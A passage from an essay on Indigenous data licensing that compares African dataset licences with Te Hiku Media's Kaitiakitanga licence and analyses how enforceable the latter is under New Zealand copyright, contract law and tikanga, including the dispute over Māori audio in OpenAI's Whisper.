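Two African licences try to favour local users without a guardian judging every request. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, by the legal scholars Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino and their colleagues, sets different terms depending on where users live. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a summary from a law centre at Strathmore University, explains that users in developing countries get the data free of royalties. They must share any modified version under the same licence and only within developing countries. Users elsewhere must pay royalties or provide another benefit before using the data. Anyone who breaks the terms loses their rights but regains them by correcting the problem within 30 days.

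In the worked case, a company in California would know from the start that it had to pay or offer something in return. But the rule would work badly for Māori because New Zealand is a rich country, so a developer in Kaitaia would fall into the same paying group as the company in California. Te Hiku decides case by case, which is slower but means it can recognise a disadvantaged people within a wealthy state.

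The Nwulite Obodo licence has had little use so far. CIPIT's *NOODL* page reports that Maseno University adopted it in 2025 for data in Dholuo, a Kenyan language. In April 2026, Tarkowski still described it as one licence applied to one dataset. He also names Te Hiku's licence as an important precursor.

The Esethu licence covers ten hours of recordings of eight people reading isiXhosa, a South African language. Research use is free under a Creative Commons non-commercial licence. Companies need a separate commercial licence, and those that aren't African must pay a fee. Rajab and colleagues count a company as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African. The commercial agreement requires all proceeds to go towards making more datasets in isiXhosa or another African language. Te Hiku's published terms contain no such promise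 about money.

Rajab and colleagues project that reinvestment could expand the dataset from 10 to 893 hours in a year. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of the cost of creating the dataset and grows by 20% a quarter. On those figures alone, a year's revenue would be about 16% of the original cost, enough for less than two more hours at the same price. The projection must therefore depend on other assumptions. It also relies on hoped-for sales, so it is not yet evidence that the model works.

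The Esethu paper credits "Kaitiakitanga Māori Data Sovereignty Licenses" as an inspiration, but it cites licences that Taiuru published on his own website. These are easy to confuse with Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga Licence, but they are separate, and Te Hiku is not the kaitiaki of data under them.

### An open release with doubts

Vukosi Marivate and colleagues made the opposite choice for Swivuriso, a collection of about 3,000 hours of speech in seven South African languages. They released it under CC BY 4.0, so any company may use it commercially if it gives credit. Yet they write that their choice "underscores the shortcomings of standard licenses", and that such licences can undermine community ownership. They recommend the Nwulite Obodo and Esethu licences as signs of a fairer approach. Okorie co-wrote the paper, and Marivate had worked on both licences.

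They explain the choice as a desire for openness. Funding may make it harder to choose anything else, since Creative Commons says funders often insist on CC BY or CC0 for publicly funded research. The Gates Foundation and Meta funded Swivuriso, but the paper doesn't say that either required an open licence.

The open release usefully lets anyone download the data and train a recogniser on it. When the team did this with an existing recogniser, its word error rate for Setswana fell from 223% to 13%. (The rate can exceed 100% when a recogniser inserts many words that nobody said.) But a foreign company could do the same and owe the speakers nothing beyond what they were paid for recording. The team also published a statement restricting uses such as voice cloning, but CC BY permits use for any purpose, so the statement may add little.

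### Te Taka Keegan's voice model

Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, has gone further than Te Hiku in looking for the right guardian. He and his student Kingsley Eng built a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect from 7 hours and 45 minutes of recordings by Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher. They used open-source software and a Google grant that Keegan says came without conditions. When 68 fluent speakers tried to tell the synthetic voice from the real one, they were right 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

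Many researchers publish their models, but Keegan is withholding this one while he talks to Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, the three iwi to which Katipa belongs. He told Spectrum that guardianship "needs to sit with them" and not with the university. He said the voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property rules, but in Māori terms it is a treasure from her ancestors that she protects for her grandchildren.

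This is closer to Merata Kawharu's account of kaitiakitanga than a large shared dataset can be. One speaker has known iwi, who can discuss what should happen to her voice. Te Hiku recorded so many people in 2018 that consulting every speaker's iwi would take far longer. A speech recogniser needs many different voices, so Te Hiku couldn't have avoided this problem by recording one person.

Keegan sees his work as supporting Te Hiku's while giving each iwi a way to make its own voice, and he has offered to help others do the same. Consulting even three iwi takes time. Keegan told 1News in September 2025 that the discussions were unfinished, and they were still under way when Spectrum published its article in May 2026.

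## Can the licence be enforced, and what do lawyers and scholars say?

Te Hiku has a good chance of enforcing its terms against a developer who has signed an agreement with it, but very little chance against a company that collected Māori speech elsewhere. Its chances against people who copy its recordings without signing anything fall in between, and depend on copyright law and probably on the country where they did the copying. Te Hiku can also appeal to tikanga, which New Zealand courts take more seriously now than they did in 2018, when Te Hiku wrote the licence.

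### What copyright covers

Under New Zealand's *Copyright Act 1994*, a literary work can be "written, spoken, or sung". An elder who tells a story on tape may therefore own copyright in the telling. The sound recording has a separate copyright, which probably belongs to Te Hiku if it arranged the recording.

Te Hiku supplied the sentences that volunteers read aloud in 2018, so the readers wrote nothing, and Te Hiku's claim rests on the recordings and on the collection as a whole. Copyright doesn't cover facts or data as such, but the University of Auckland's *What is copyright?* explains that it does cover a compilation of data. The same guide lists parliamentary debates among the works that have no copyright, so the researchers with the labelled database of debates can claim copyright only in what they added.

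Te Hiku's promise to the speakers complicates enforcement. If the speakers legally "still own" their audio, as Te Mihinga Komene remembered being told, Te Hiku may need their authority before it can sue over the recordings. The Act requires an exclusive licence to be in writing and signed by or on behalf of the copyright owner, so Te Hiku's ability to sue could depend largely on what volunteers agreed to when they joined the website.

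A trained model is harder to classify. Computer programs count as literary works, so copyright can cover Te Hiku's code, but a model consists mostly of numbers calculated from recordings. The Act recognises computer-generated works, which have no human author, and the law firm AJ Park's *Copyright in works created by AI* notes that even these must be original. A court might or might not accept that a speech model qualifies. This uncertainty matters most for Rongo, which runs on the user's phone, where a determined engineer could try to extract the model. Te Hiku can protect the models on its own servers by not releasing them.

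### Training on someone else's recordings

"Copying" in the Act includes storing a work in any digital format, so a company that downloads Te Hiku's recordings to train a model has already copied them and would need permission or an exception. The legal scholar Alex Sims (2026) explains in *Copyright law review targets AI 'trained' on creative works* that New Zealand allows only "fair dealing", which is much narrower than American fair use.

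Sims compares fair use with New Zealand's fair dealing using *Bartz v Anthropic*, an American case about books used to train the chatbot Claude. Anthropic agreed to pay US$1.5 billion over pirated copies, but the judge accepted that scanning books Anthropic had bought, and training on them, was fair use. Sims thinks Anthropic's conduct would be extremely unlikely to count as fair dealing in New Zealand.

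That helps Te Hiku only if New Zealand law applies. Copyright works country by country, so Te Hiku would probably have to challenge copying in California under American law. Sims criticises the *Bartz* ruling for ignoring the market in which authors could have sold licences for AI training. Te Hiku could make that argument with some force. In *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023), Peter-Lucas Jones said Te Hiku had turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. Those offers suggest companies would pay for the recordings if they couldn't take them.

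### Four mismatches

Even where copyright applies, it protects something different from what a kaitiaki is supposed to protect. *Māori Data Futures Hui* reports that Tai Ahu, then chief executive of the Hineuru Iwi Trust, described four such mismatches at the 2019 meeting at Te Aurere.

Ahu first argued that the law protects expressions of knowledge but not the knowledge itself. Te Hiku can object if a company copies a recording of an elder explaining a Far North idiom, but not if the company's staff learn the idiom from the recording and teach it to paying customers. No one can own te reo Māori through copyright. The distinction between expression and knowledge is hard to apply to speech models because training one requires copying recordings, but the finished model mostly retains information about how the language sounds.

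Intellectual property law also protects authors and creators, while kaitiaki are often a wider group. A hapū has no copyright in a story merely because its ancestors composed it. Lynell Tuffery Huria, an intellectual property lawyer, told the same meeting that someone who adjusts an old story can get copyright in the new telling. A stranger who did this could have a stronger legal claim than the descendants.

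Ahu then contrasted a creator's right to exclusive use with a kaitiaki's responsibility to uphold the mana of a taonga (treasure). An owner may sell a right, or give it up as people do with CC0. Te Hiku can use copyright to carry out its responsibility, but copyright doesn't oblige it to. If a future board sold the archive, copyright in the recordings would pass to the buyer, and the speakers' families couldn't use copyright to stop the sale.

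The fourth mismatch is that individuals hold intellectual property rights, whereas kaitiaki owe their responsibilities collectively. Te Hiku deals with this better than most, because it can act for all five iwi it belongs to. A family or an iwi from elsewhere would still have to persuade Te Hiku to act.

Another problem, Tuffery Huria pointed out, is that intellectual property rights expire, while Māori rights and responsibilities last forever. MBIE, the business ministry, says on its page *Updates to the Copyright Act* that New Zealand has promised in trade agreements to extend copyright for most works to 70 years from the creator's death or from publication. A term of 70 years from publication would protect a recording first released in 1991 until about 2061, when many of the speaker's grandchildren could still be alive.

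### What a signature adds

Ahu saw contracts as a way around some of these problems, because the parties can agree to almost any terms. The signed agreement for the Papa Reo API is an example. If a company used the API to transcribe its own recordings and then trained a rival model on the transcripts, Te Hiku would struggle to show copyright infringement. But if the company had signed an agreement not to build Māori corpora, Te Hiku could sue it for breach of contract.

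A signature also proves that the company knew the terms and accepted them. If the terms appear only in a notice on a web page, the company can argue that it never read them or never agreed to them. A notice makes it hard for a copier to claim that it thought the material was free to use, but it can't by itself create duties that copyright law doesn't already impose.

Te Hiku can also switch off a developer's access, which is quicker than suing. A company whose product depends on the API would probably take that threat more seriously than a lawsuit from a small charity.

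Contracts generally bind only the people who make them. If a licensee passes transcripts to a second company, Te Hiku can sue the licensee but has no agreement with the second company. To sue that company, Te Hiku would have to rely on copyright, or perhaps argue that the material was confidential. By then the transcripts might be in a training set that Te Hiku couldn't inspect.

Whether a licence can be enforced depends on its wording as much as on whether it was signed. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) lists conditions for a project involving Te Hiku. Nobody could make money from access to the recordings, the material had to have been broadcast already, and it could be reused only in ways the parties had agreed. A judge could look at accounts and broadcast schedules to decide whether someone had broken these conditions.

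It would be much harder to decide whether a developer's plans fit tikanga and Māori values. The vagueness of that test matters little when Te Hiku is considering an application, because it can refuse without proving anything. It would matter more if Te Hiku later wanted to end an agreement with a developer who said the product was proper. A court might then hear evidence about the relevant tikanga, treat the question as one for Te Hiku to decide, or find the term too uncertain to enforce.

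### Tikanga in court

The courts have become more willing to hear such evidence. The leading case is *Ellis v R* (2022), a criminal appeal in the Supreme Court of New Zealand. Peter Ellis, convicted of child sexual abuse, died before the court could hear his appeal, and the judges had to decide whether it could continue. In June 2020 they heard argument about whether tikanga was relevant, and that September they let the appeal continue. In 2022 they gave their reasons and, in a separate judgment, overturned his convictions.

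All the Supreme Court judges agreed that tikanga has been and will be recognised in developing the common law where it is relevant, as the law firm Russell McVeagh explains in *Supreme Court considers place of tikanga in the law*. A majority also abolished the colonial test for Māori custom, which had required a custom to be general among Māori, consistent with statute and reasonable. According to *The Intertwining of Tikanga into Aotearoa's Common Law*, the court didn't replace the test.

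Dropping the requirement that a custom be general should help Te Hiku, because its licence relies on customs that vary between iwi and hapū. Under the old test, an opponent could have pointed out that other Māori followed different customs.

In slides on tikanga and the law, Snelgar (2024) separates three kinds of case. In the first, claimants rely on a custom to establish a right, usually over property. In the second, such as *Ellis*, judges weigh the values of tikanga alongside other considerations. In the third, such as a case brought by Ngāti Whātua Ōrākei, the parties ask a court to decide what tikanga is in a specific situation. A dispute over the API agreement would probably be closest to the Ngāti Whātua case, since the contract itself would make tikanga the standard.

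That would be difficult if the two sides disagreed about the tikanga. Chapman Tripp's *Weaving tikanga Māori and the common law into new cloth*, another law firm's commentary, says that tikanga can now decide a case, but that *Ellis* left open how lower courts should handle contested tikanga. *A New Era of Tikanga Jurisprudence* (2024) likewise leaves it to later courts to work out how and when tikanga forms part of the common law. RNZ's *Can the courts measure mana?* discusses two cases after *Ellis* in which courts were still grappling with the idea of mana. The licence requires respect for mana, so it would raise the same difficulty.

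Māori disagree about speech technology. In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, data specialist Karaitiana Taiuru argues that machine recognition of te reo is colonisation whether Māori or outsiders build it, and that traditional stories warn against recording the voice. If a judge accepted that as the relevant tikanga, Te Hiku's own speech recogniser would breach it. Te Hiku could reply that its elders and iwi approved its work, which is a good answer for the Far North but not necessarily for speakers from elsewhere.

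*Ellis* also has critics. Peter Watts KC objects that neither Ellis nor the complainants were Māori and that neither side had raised tikanga until the court did, according to LawFuel's summary of his article in *Tikanga, Ellis, and a Legal Earthquake*. Harvey (2025) argues in *Tikanga and law evolution* that tikanga was law "by Māori for Māori" and that courts used to insist on a real Māori connection to the facts. According to The Law Association, the minority judges in *Ellis* thought it might be better to wait for a Law Commission study before making broad statements about tikanga.

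These criticisms matter less for the licence than for criminal appeals. A developer who signs Te Hiku's agreement has accepted tikanga by signing, and the connection to Māori is obvious. A company that has signed nothing could use the criticisms much more effectively.

### Whisper

One such company is OpenAI, which released Whisper, a multilingual speech recogniser, on 21 September 2022. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio found online with matching transcripts. OpenAI released the models and the code to run them, but not the recordings.

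In early 2023, four people behind Te Hiku's language technology responded with *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They asked why Whisper had drawn so little criticism when artists were attacking image generators for copying their work. In a passage that Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, they also asked where OpenAI got its Indigenous data and who gave it the right to build on that data and release the result. They put OpenAI's Māori audio at 1,381 hours, more than four times what Te Hiku had collected in its ten-day contest.

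The true amount may be smaller, because OpenAI used software to identify the language of the audio, and it was sometimes badly wrong. Radford and colleagues found that most of their supposed 9,000 hours of Welsh translation data was English speech with English captions. They don't report a similar check for Māori. Whisper's results give some reason for doubt, since its best version in 2022 had a word error rate of 38.5% on a Māori test, compared with 4.2% in English. Te Hiku's first recogniser reached 14% with far less data, though on a different test.

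Te Hiku's licence gives it almost no legal power over OpenAI's Whisper. To sue for copyright infringement, Te Hiku would need to show that OpenAI copied its recordings, and OpenAI hasn't published a list of what it used. Te Hiku's recordings may not have been in the training data at all. OpenAI trained Whisper on audio with transcripts, which much of Te Hiku's archive lacked, and the 2018 volunteers made their recordings for a private collection. If the Māori speech came from other broadcasters or from people's own videos, any copyright belongs to them. OpenAI also never signed an agreement with Te Hiku.

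The remaining argument is that the speech of Māori people is a taonga no matter who recorded it, so tikanga should govern its use. *Ellis* gives a New Zealand judge a reason to consider this argument. But accepting it would go well beyond what *Ellis* decided, and a judge in California would not be bound by that case.

A discussion on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, shows how little anyone outside OpenAI could do. In the discussion, titled *Māori language governance & removal*, a user called mmitchell proposed consulting Māori and retraining Whisper without their language. Another user, who was helping with the models on the site, replied that only OpenAI had the data and could retrain the models. He suggested a setting that would stop a copy of Whisper from choosing Māori as its output language. That would hide the ability in one copy but leave all the others unchanged.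 A user called mahelona, presumably Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku, answered that they didn't want the data, but wanted to know what it was and how OpenAI had obtained it.

Other developers have since built on Whisper. One trained the small model further on FLEURS, a public set of recorded sentences, and needed nothing from Te Hiku. The result, *Whisper Small Maori*, is on Hugging Face under an Apache licence, which allows commercial use. Its error rate is about 30%, roughly half what OpenAI reported for the original model of that size.

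The same is true of text. A University of Waikato report on building a Māori language model lists Wikipedia articles, government documents and university theses as public sources. Material like this may explain ChatGPT's fluent Māori.

Te Hiku still seemed to be ahead in speech recognition at the end of 2024. In *Future-proofing te reo with data science*, Cleary (2024) cited *Time* magazine's report that Te Hiku's recogniser did better than attempts by large technology companies. General speech models have had time to improve since then, so Te Hiku may no longer be ahead.

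### Soft rights and slow reform

Kukutai places some of the Māori data tools she surveys at the "soft" end of data rights, as opposed to formal law. These include digital labels that communities attach to material in museums and databases to explain how others should treat it. She says the traditional knowledge labels aren't legally enforceable. The API agreement is firmer because it is a contract, but the published licence works much like a label for anyone who hasn't signed that agreement.

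New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law, and Kukutai adds that the Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy rights. A speaker might be able to complain if her own voice is misused, but her iwi has no privacy right in its members' speech. Kukutai concludes that Māori communities may be the best defence.

Katharina Ruckstuhl, a scholar at the University of Otago, is more hopeful about official attitudes. She finds that public bodies in New Zealand now accept Māori data as a taonga. The Data and Statistics Act 2022, for example, recognises Māori interests in how the government collects and uses data. This is progress, but it gives Te Hiku no claim against a private company overseas.

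Ruckstuhl's example from her own iwi, Ngāi Tahu, shows how little protection commercial law offers. The iwi makes a perfume called Mea from the resin of taramea, a mountain plant it regards as a taonga. It has a trademark on the name "Mea" and copyright in its website. But scientific articles about the plant belong to their authors, and some government websites don't mention Ngāi Tahu's connection with it.

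In 2011 the Waitangi Tribunal recommended a much larger reform of intellectual property law. The Tribunal investigates breaches of the Treaty of Waitangi, which the British Crown and Māori chiefs signed in 1840. Its report on Wai 262, a claim lodged in 1991, found that the Crown had failed to protect the relationship between kaitiaki and taonga. Only Parliament can make the recommended changes, and the government gave its first formal response in August 2019. In 2024 Kukutai still described the lack of enforceable intellectual property rights as a formidable barrier for Indigenous peoples.

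A second Tribunal report, in 2021, came closer to Te Hiku's concerns. According to Ruckstuhl, the Tribunal found that the Crown had played down the risks to Māori from trade rules on moving data across borders. The government changed how it negotiates trade agreements as a result, but the report gave Māori organisations no new right to sue.

The next change may come from copyright reform. MBIE says Cabinet has asked the commerce minister to report by 31 March 2027 on a possible copyright framework for generative AI. AI companies have lobbied governments for exceptions that would let them train on works found online. Sims writes that the Australian and British governments considered such exceptions but backed away after creators protested. In 2025 New Zealand's government had given no sign of wanting one, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *AI companies want copyright exemptions*.

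Under an exception, a company could copy the recordings in Te Hiku's online archive to train a model, whatever the licence said, as long as it did the copying in New Zealand. Moving the recordings behind a login might keep them outside the exception. Another planned reform would help, because by May 2028 New Zealand must extend its law on digital locks to make breaking one unlawful in itself, with limited exceptions. But each barrier would also make the recordings harder to reach for the families Te Hiku put them online for.
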